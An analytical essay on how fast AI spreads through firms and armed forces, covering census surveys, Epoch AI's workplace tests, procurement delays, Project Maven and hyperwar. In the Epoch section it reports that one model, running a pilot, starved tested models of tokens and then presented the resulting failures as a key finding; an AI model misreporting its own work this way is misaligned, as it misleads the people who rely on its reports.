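Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped. With the new wording, it rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

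Large firms are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the October release, in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 per cent over six surveys. Use varies as much by industry as by firm size. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in May about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, against roughly 14 per cent in retail.

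In the European Union, 13.5 per cent of firms used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat, which counts only firms with ten or more employees. The American and European figures are not directly comparable, but both have been rising quickly.

Other sources give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, apparently from the records of the payments company Ramp. Part of the gap arises because the census figures count every firm equally, whether it is a corner shop or a bank, and most American firms are tiny.

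Individuals have adopted AI faster still. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 to 41 per cent between August 2024 and November 2025, and the share of adults who used it outside work rose from 36 to 50 per cent. By comparison, electric motors still drove less than a twentieth of American factory machinery seventeen years after Edison's New York station opened.

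A firm counts as an AI user whether its staff consult a chatbot once or run the whole business on it. Most of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, yet average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, or just under 0.5 per cent a year. In the census supplement that Tabarrok cites, 95.7 per cent of firms reported no effect on their total employment.

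Narayanan roughly estimates that, with about 40 per cent of American adults using generative AI, the technology is used in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of the country's working hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in half of all working hours would raise productivity by only about an eighth. That would be a large gain by normal standards, but far smaller than the changes in *AI 2027*.

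AI has spread faster than electricity did, but its measured effects remain small. Narayanan and Kapoor are right so far about the gap between use and effect. Their prediction that the transformation will take decades needs more evidence, because the surveys cover only the past few years and mostly models much weaker than today's.

### When a good score is not enough

The surveys also can't show whether the effects are small because organisations are slow to use AI that could already do the work or because the AI isn't yet good enough. The research group Epoch AI has some evidence from its own office. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee.

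The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) treat that as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

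*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. The benchmark index did not show the large difference between the two leaders on real tasks, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and products.

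The same study also provides some support for the opposing view. Epoch is small, knows AI well and has no procurement office. When Fable 5.1 became able to make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the test. The model's ability had held adoption back, and better models can remove that obstacle. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's rise from 65 to 82 per cent closed about half of its remaining gap within weeks. Work that falls just short of the standard still needs a person to check and fix it, so the savings may stay small for a long time and then arrive for many tasks at once.

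Freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional. When the centre launched the test, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to that standard. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. That still leaves more than four fifths of the projects undone, but progress has not been slow.

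### Could AI install itself?

A sufficiently capable AI might redesign the workplace around it, which an electric motor could not do. It could study how a firm works, write the software that connects old systems, train the staff and correct its own mistakes. If an old firm refused to change, a new one could start with AI workers and take its customers. The shortage of engineers that matters so much in Ding's theory would disappear, because AI would do the engineers' work.

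Alexander argues more broadly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits. He also disputes the view that safety concerns could delay adoption for decades. The rapid growth of personal use gives his argument some support, since many people started using chatbots at work without waiting for a formal plan.

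Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. An AI could write a perfect plan for modernising air traffic control, but somebody would still have to pay for it, certify it and accept the blame if it failed. This answer is stronger for some of their speed limits than for others. Capable AI could shorten learning curves and do much of the technical integration. It would struggle more with laws and divided authority, though a government that feared falling behind a rival might change its rules quickly.

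Narayanan and Kapoor believe that an AI able to manage its own diffusion could not emerge from a laboratory alone. It would need long experience of real workplaces, which it could get only by spreading through them first. If they are right, AI would already be in wide use by the time it could manage its own diffusion. The AI 2027 team expects automated research to produce such a system without that long experience. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a fully capable AI before AI is widely adopted, and less about how fast it would spread once built.

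Narayanan and Kapoor said this themselves in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who organised the effort. All six accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also accept that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their framework would have failed in that case.

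Their nearer-term expectations were surprisingly close. Both sides thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033, and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

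The group also agreed that developers should disclose more about their safety measures and that governments should build up their own expertise. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but opposed giving current systems autonomous control over critical infrastructure. They thought rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for a hidden intelligence explosion, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one.

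## How armed forces adopt AI, and how long it takes

In peacetime, armies face less pressure than companies to adopt useful technology because they have no customers to lose to a competitor. They can keep old equipment and habits for decades before a war reveals how much the delay has weakened them. Security analysts who think adoption sets the pace therefore pay close attention to budgets, contracts and security reviews.

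### Adoption in the security scenarios

Several scenario sets written for governments mention adoption, but few make events depend on it. The RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, sorted by how many actors develop AGI and whom it makes more powerful. In the scenario most favourable to America's allies, American companies, universities and defence organisations integrate AGI quickly and rivals cannot keep up. In another, the US government controls AGI directly, and foreign competitors are more than a year behind in building it and years behind in fielding it. In a third, China gains influence because it leads in spreading AI through its economy and society.

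Slow adoption would undermine the first of these outcomes, but Pavel and colleagues assume the speed of adoption without explaining it. Their scenarios include no late budgets or generals who refuse to reorganise. They tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and warn that the results may reflect those experts' focus on technology. RAND's earlier study, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), has the same gap. Its four scenarios depend on who controls AI development, although the experts consulted for it thought the United States could fall behind in fitting AI into its systems.

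In March 2025 about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists economic and military decline through slow adoption among the main risks. But its five scenarios, chosen from 30 possible worlds, differ in how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. The paper lists the rate of adoption among further variables that readers may want to change.

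Adoption drives events in two of the five scenarios. In "AI Stall", AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, yet economies change rapidly as firms and governments learn to use what they have. In "Precarious Precipice", AI keeps improving but falls short of AGI, and countries that are quick to adopt it overtake the others. Governments in that scenario risk falling behind if they adopt too little and exposing critical systems to unforeseen failures if they adopt too much. In the remaining three scenarios, superintelligence arrives and adoption hardly matters. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the stall, the only scenario in which adoption alone drives change, "highly unrealistic" and include it partly to isolate the effects of diffusion.

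Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND give adoption a larger role. In *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, they argued that the United States is in five races with China. Their shorter essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes four of these as races to invent AI, to integrate it into security organisations, to integrate it into the economy and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both countries should avoid. They think the United States may lead narrowly in invention but is weaker elsewhere. Its security agencies get new models late, buy slowly and resist changing how they work. Since the best Chinese models are only months behind, they expect the advantage to go to whoever uses the technology most effectively.

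That conclusion depends on the gap between the two countries' laboratories staying small. If one country's laboratories pulled years ahead in a few months, as in the research-driven scenarios, good procurement would not be enough for the other to make up the difference.

### Money and the willingness to reorganise

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they must change to use it. The cost is lower if the technology also has a commercial market. Change is easier for an organisation that spends money on experiments, defines its purpose broadly and is young enough not to have accumulated too many offices that can veto change.

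Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change. The Royal Navy had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but it long used aircraft mainly to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to make the carrier the centre of the fleet. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because it did not fit their established methods and structures.

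Horowitz later applied the theory to AI. He argued that if military AI comes mostly from commercial technology, many countries will be able to afford it, a first mover will struggle to keep its lead, and who benefits will depend on organisation. Prices so far are consistent with this. A Ford-class aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading AI laboratories were capped at $200 million each. Training a frontier model costs far more, but an army can buy access without paying the full cost of the model. The argument would not hold if a laboratory or its government refused to sell.

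Horowitz's cases are mostly distinct innovations. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply Ding's argument about general-purpose technologies to war and predict slower change. They expect such technologies to affect military power partly through the civilian economy. Electricity, for example, changed communications, gunnery and submarines, but no single purchase made an army "electric". Armed forces backed by a strong electrical industry gained the most.

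On Horowitz's theory, a well-organised army could gain a lot from one AI application within a few years. But Ding and Dafoe would expect the larger gains only after AI has changed maintenance, design, production and many other activities, most of them outside the army's control.

### From a stated need to a working system

An American military command that wants an AI system to plan its ammunition deliveries must first write down what it needs. For 22 years, major requirements went through a joint review involving all the services. Official guidance allowed 103 days, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the documents it sampled had met that target and that the Joint Staff had never measured how long reviews took. Modelling based on 20 Navy documents gives an average of 852 days to prepare and approve the two main documents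 in sequence. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to abolish the joint review process within 120 days and return the task to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

The next step is funding. The Pentagon starts work on a budget about two years before Congress approves it, Breaking Defense reports. *Defense Resourcing for the Future* (Sayer, 2024) points out that to start something new in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, the department needed to have the idea in 2023 or earlier. Lara Sayer directed the staff of a commission that Congress set up to examine the Pentagon's planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE) system. The commission's final report adds that Congress often passes budgets late (Commission on PPBE Reform, 2024). Stopgap laws then keep existing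 programmes going but generally forbid new ones.

Officials can also move money that Congress has already approved, which takes about three months or longer. They often need to, because Congress provides separate funds for developing equipment and for buying it. The Army's TITAN intelligence system, for example, would draw on two kinds of funds through four budget lines. Separating development from purchasing suits a tank, which engineers design before a factory builds it, but works badly for AI software, which developers never really finish.

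Awarding a contract usually takes less time than people expect, but large contracts have become slower to award. The median time between inviting offers and awarding a contract fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, according to Federal News Network. Those figures cover all contracts above $250,000, including those for routine supplies. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) reports that the median for contracts above $50 million rose by 70 days over the same period.

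Before anyone can use software on a military network, an official must accept its security risks and grant an "authorization to operate". Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said in April 2025 that this took months or years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Hunt (2025), drawing on experience of several approvals, gives the same range in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*. Nobody seems to have better figures. For *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records and found no benchmark for how long the whole process or any stage of it takes.

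Carroll also explains why earlier approvals help less than suppliers expect. An approval covers the software together with the people who use it, their procedures and their mission, so a second command that wants the same ammunition planner for different work needs a separate approval. The process can also delay updates. A former intelligence officer described fixes for known problems "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process", and believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths. But approving an insecure system is also dangerous, because an enemy could read or alter the delivery plans.

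Testing has to show that the planner works with real units and bad data. Under the Pentagon's software pathway, a programme should demonstrate a usable capability within a year of first spending money on it. The costliest weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. An AI model that depends on a new aircraft or ship can't enter service before the aircraft or ship does.

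The planner must then exchange data with older supply systems. This step has no standard duration, but delays in the Pentagon's business software give some idea of the difficulty. In a separate GAO review, seven programmes reported delays of 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. Staff shortages make such work harder. According to MeriTalk, 40 of 48 weapon programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment reported workforce problems.

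Training and doctrine come last. Doctrine is the official account of how a force fights, and commanders train their units to follow it. In December 2018, the US Army published its concept of "multi-domain operations", which combines action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Army made the concept the basis of its main operations manual almost four years later, in October 2022, and units then had to learn it.

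These steps overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the total. Even so, two years looks optimistic for a new system that needs its own budget line. A capability added to an already approved system could arrive much sooner.

### The valley of death

Many military technologies work as prototypes but never reach the troops in quantity. People in the defence business call the gap between a successful prototype and a funded programme the "valley of death".

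The budget calendar causes much of the delay. If a start-up demonstrates the ammunition planner in November 2026, the services will already have largely settled their plans for fiscal 2028, so the planner may have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget. That money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest, almost two years after the demonstration, and a stopgap law could delay it further. Meanwhile, the start-up has to pay its engineers. *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*, a policy proposal, blames this two-year wait for slowing the adoption of new technology and urges Congress to adopt the budget commission's reforms.

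Funding explains only part of the delay. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, which programmes should complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some programmes ended without anything the military could field. Faster budgeting would not have made those technologies work. Such delays arise partly because the technology is not ready, so not all of the twelve years an average weapon programme takes is evidence that institutional adoption sets the pace.

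### Maven, Replicator and the Army's headset

Project Maven took about eight months to field its first algorithms, but six and a half years to become a formal programme. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created a small team in April 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video, and forces overseas were using its first algorithms by December. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the project, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other suppliers, including the software company Palantir, continued the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of Maven and made it a formal programme with its own long-term funding in November 2023.

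The most striking results came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which repeatedly tried out Maven in exercises and changed the software and its own procedures together. In a 2024 study, Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using the system could match a targeting cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The hundredfold difference probably overstates the software's effect, because it compares an exercise with a war. The result still supports Horowitz's emphasis on experiments, because the gain came after years of practice with a tool that had been available since 2017.

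In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, promising to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She used existing money and high-level attention to avoid the normal budget delay. By August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds of systems, according to press reports. That was far short of the target, but still fast by the Pentagon's standards. Pressure from the top could remove only some of the delay, because factories still had to build the systems and software had to make different models work together.

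The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, fared worse. It was meant to show soldiers maps, targets and night vision in front of their eyes. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that after three efforts in eight years the Army had no operational capability, and nearly 10,000 units were going into storage. The Army bought the headsets in quantity but did not adopt them, so counting contracts or deliveries would overstate adoption.

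### Frontier models on military networks

Language models have moved faster than any of these programmes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft placed a version in an isolated, top-secret government cloud in May 2024, fourteen months later, but the system still needed testing and accreditation. In November 2024, when the Claude 3.5 family was about five months old, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude models. Palantir's environment was already approved for secret data, which saved much of the work.

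In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed its prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Such agreements avoid many ordinary purchasing rules, but the products must still cross the "valley of death" between prototype and regular purchase. That December the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its roughly three million personnel access to Google's Gemini for unclassified work. More than a million people had used it within about two months. As with the business surveys, this number measures how many people tried the tool and is little evidence of whether any headquarters now works differently.

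In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth set a much shorter deadline by calling for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for future purchases and told officials to remove obstacles such as slow security approvals. The deadline is plausible for a new model that powers a website the department has already approved. It would be much harder to meet for a model that chooses targets or controls a vehicle, because testers would have to check how the whole system behaves with the new model.

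The same memorandum required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which led to the biggest dispute with a supplier since Google left Maven. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

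Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The department could have switched off a chatbot within a day if it had only been testing it, so at least some military users had built the model into their work by early 2026. The dispute also shows a risk in Horowitz's commercial route. An army that rents its AI can get it quickly, but it can also lose access quickly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model or the skill of its staff.

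### What a two-year delay costs

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that the length of task AI can handle, measured by the time skilled people need, doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose a ministry chooses the best available model and takes 24 months to field it. If that pace continues, the frontier moves ahead by

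$$\frac{24}{3.6} \approx 6.7 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{6.7} \approx 100$$

If the fielded model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, the newest model can complete tasks that take a person about 100 hours. The gap is much smaller when the delay in fielding is shorter.

| Time from choosing a model to fielding it | Doublings behind the frontier | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 |
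| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 |

The two accounts of what sets the pace are partly compatible, because faster research widens the capability gap caused by slow fielding. Suppose one country's laboratories are six months behind its rival's, but its army fields models in 12 months instead of 24. Its soldiers use a model equivalent to the frontier of 18 months ago, while the rival's soldiers use one from 24 months ago. Despite the weaker laboratories, its fielded model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. If its laboratories were more than 12 months behind, the rival would have the better fielded model.

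The factor of 100 does not mean that an army with the new model would be 100 times as effective. METR's measure is based largely on software tasks and records the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A commander planning ammunition deliveries needs a much higher success rate, and may gain nothing from a model that can work alone for 100 hours if trucks and roads are the constraint. The calculation also assumes that the ministry does not change its choice of model for two years. If it instead builds a system that accepts new models, and installs one every month, the two-year delay applies only once, and later models trail the frontier by about a third of a doubling. But its staff would then have to adjust their procedures and checks to a new model every month, and the Army needed almost four years to turn one concept into doctrine.

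## Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

An army can take years to adopt an AI system and then use it to make decisions in seconds. Military writers who call AI a revolution in speed usually mean the speed of those decisions. Their theory is about combat, and it could be right even if AI research never accelerated.

### Taking people out of the cycle

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. In a passage quoted by the American Security Project, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. Colonel John Boyd, who devised the loop, held that fighters repeat it constantly and that whoever completes it faster can act before the opponent understands what is happening.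 Allen and Husain expected automation to cut the time it takes to almost nothing.

In an extract from their book *Hyperwar*, Husain and Allen argue that an army would no longer run short of people to make decisions, because software is easy to copy. Machines could direct many sensors and weapons at once, so a small force could gather at a weak point, strike and scatter before the enemy sent reinforcements. They also expect supply to become simpler, since robots need only energy and ammunition. This last claim is the weakest, because somebody still has to build the drones, arm them and bring them within range.

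People would still set the broad aims. In an interview with C4ISRNet (2017), Husain said that humans decide whether to start a war, and that a person may need to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in smaller conflicts. He warned that reducing human control too much too soon would make forces less safe, but that keeping too much would leave them vulnerable to a faster enemy.

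Chinese officers and military academics were discussing a similar idea. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported from Chinese-language sources that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat to reach a "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up. People could then no longer be "in the loop", approving each action, but only "on the loop", supervising machines that act without waiting for them. The term is also used in arguments about runaway AI progress, but here it refers to the limits of human reaction time. Kania's study covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

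Much of the Chinese interest came from the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, after which the PLA held high-level seminars on what the result meant for command. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison leaves out most of what makes war slow, because Go players can see the whole board and a stone is in position as soon as they place it.

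Kania found no official strategy and no consensus. She thought the PLA's habit of distrusting subordinates could lead commanders to rely on software instead, or to refuse to delegate to software too. Interest in the idea continued, and CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) draws on 52 Chinese articles from the following three years about a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. These articles are evidence of what officers discuss, but only weak evidence of what the PLA can do.

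### When automated forces react to each other

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, takes the prospect seriously and fears it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he argues that military spending on AI is far too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that countries could still end up in an "arms race in speed". If one side automates its reactions, the other has to follow or risk being too slow. Both may end up with less control over their own forces, and neither with an advantage. Political leaders would then be trying to end a war that moves faster than they can make decisions.

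Scharre draws an analogy with the stock market, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden "flash crashes". He worries that automated weapons could start a "flash war" in the same way. Suppose two fleets have automated defences that answer each incoming shot with two of their own. One accidental shot brings two in reply, then four, and the tenth reply contains 1,024. If each reply takes two seconds, the fleets reach that point in 20 seconds. If officers need 20 minutes to approve each reply, it takes more than three hours, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other.

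Real ships would run out of missiles much sooner, and their missiles would take time to arrive. Escalation within seconds is therefore most plausible between forces at very close range or inside computer networks. Stock exchanges now use "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent because nobody can call a timeout.

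Scharre also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned the warning as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models can reason about context and stakes, which older automation could not. Her objection to the Petrov example is fair, but two reasonable systems could still misread each other too quickly for anyone to intervene.

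### Three speeds

Arguments about fast war often conflate the pace of combat decisions, the pace at which armed forces adopt AI, and the pace at which AI itself improves, which can differ greatly. Since at least the 1980s, decades before modern AI, warships have had automatic missile defences that can react faster than any crew. An AI laboratory could also make ten years of progress in one year while the navy kept its old software.

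Hyperwar is a claim about combat decisions. It presupposes adoption, because an army can't fight at machine speed until it has bought the machines, connected them and given them authority to act. Allen and Husain came to treat this as the hard part. The summary of their 2021 talk, *AI Will Change War*, describes the technical transformation as already "at our doorstep" and organisational change as America's challenge. The theory doesn't require AGI or an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't explain what drives AI progress. In 2017 Husain mentioned an exponential curve of technology and wanted the United States to lead in AI research, but he took the curve as given.

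Combat speed can still affect adoption. A force that fears a faster enemy may field systems before testing them properly. Scharre draws this warning from the V-22 Osprey aircraft program. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

Suppose an air force detects a missile launcher. Officers take 20 minutes to identify it, check it and approve an attack. Moving an aircraft into position and flying the weapon to the target take another 30. AI then cuts the decision to 20 seconds, a third of a minute, which makes it 60 times faster. The whole attack speeds up by much less:

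$$\frac{20 + 30}{\tfrac{1}{3} + 30} \approx 1.65$$

Under the bottleneck rule, even an instantaneous decision would raise this only to 1.67, because the gain depends almost entirely on how much physical delay remains.

| Type of attack | Physical delay | Total time before | Total time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missile | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 30 minutes 20 seconds | 1.65 |
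| Armed drone already nearby | 2 minutes | 22 minutes | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 9.4 |
| Command sent over a computer network | 1 second | 20 minutes 1 second | 21 seconds | 57 |

A 1.65-fold speed-up can still decide the outcome. If the launcher drives away after 40 minutes, only the new process is fast enough to hit it. Faster approval also increases the number of targets much more than it speeds up any single attack. A team that approves one target at a time can approve 72 a day at 20 minutes each and 4,320 at 20 seconds each. At that rate, the air force runs short of aircraft and bombs, or of targets worth hitting.

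Cyber operations come closest to hyperwar because they require so little physical movement. Husain expected the next war between major powers to open with a cyber attack, which machines could start and control. But the calculation in the table assumes that the attackers are already inside the enemy's network. Finding a flaw and getting in can take far longer, though much of that work is analysis, which better AI can speed up. Progress in the laboratory could therefore change cyber combat more directly than combat with aircraft. Repairs may still take a long time if the victim has to replace equipment.

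### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). So far AI has mainly shortened the last part of an attack. In Radio Svoboda's *Found, Struck, Now Without an Operator*, Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes a user saying that the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and aim at it when the user can't see it.

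Defenders of the speed thesis believe that hyperwar has already begun in Ukraine. *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) applies the term to drones working with AI-assisted battle networks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, considers the war one of the largest military revolutions in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), though he runs a company that makes AI-enabled drones for Ukraine.

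Scharre is more cautious. He told 80,000 Hours that people still controlled most of the drones remotely and that the drones didn't coordinate with one another. The larger change would come with swarms that plan together, and he thought a battlefield singularity might be several decades away. The war in Ukraine may bring full autonomy sooner. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees it pushing both armies towards weapons that choose their own targets.

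Speed is only one reason for automating. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because the country is short of soldiers. The war had already lasted more than four years when Kasapoğlu called it hyperwar. Neither army has won quickly with faster weapons because both have them, which fits Scharre's account of a speed race better than the hope that speed would give one side a decisive advantage.

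### Two operations against Iran

In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and dropped 14 very large bombs on two nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. The attack was quick because the crews had almost nothing left to decide. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli points out that planners had made the important choices beforehand. Engineers had spent years developing and testing the bomb for such targets.

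American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or one every 86 seconds. That was more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Palantir's Maven system to generate and rank targets, a day after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans made the final decisions (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

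Warnings to aircrews sped up even more. People would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to move top-secret intelligence to a cockpit. AI tools do it in two or three seconds, at least 400 times faster, though the pilot still has to turn the aircraft away in time. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that the tools had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he gave no number (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

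The physical side of the campaign did not speed up to match. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The average after the first day was about 325 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. The comparison with the first day is rough, because air campaigns often begin with a long list of fixed targets prepared in advance. Kane and Chaudhry put Maven's later capacity at 5,000 targets in one day, so the software could apparently propose far more targets than the forces were striking. The campaign also depended on physically deploying troops, and about 50,000 American service members were in the region by March. The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) argues that AI got the credit for work that satellites mostly did.

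Supporters regard the campaign as proof. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, concluded that the United States had completed a revolution in the speed of military power. Cooper said that American forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days, but by July he reported that they had mostly run out of designated targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The evidence supports him on this point, since Iran kept fighting after American forces had mostly run out of targets.

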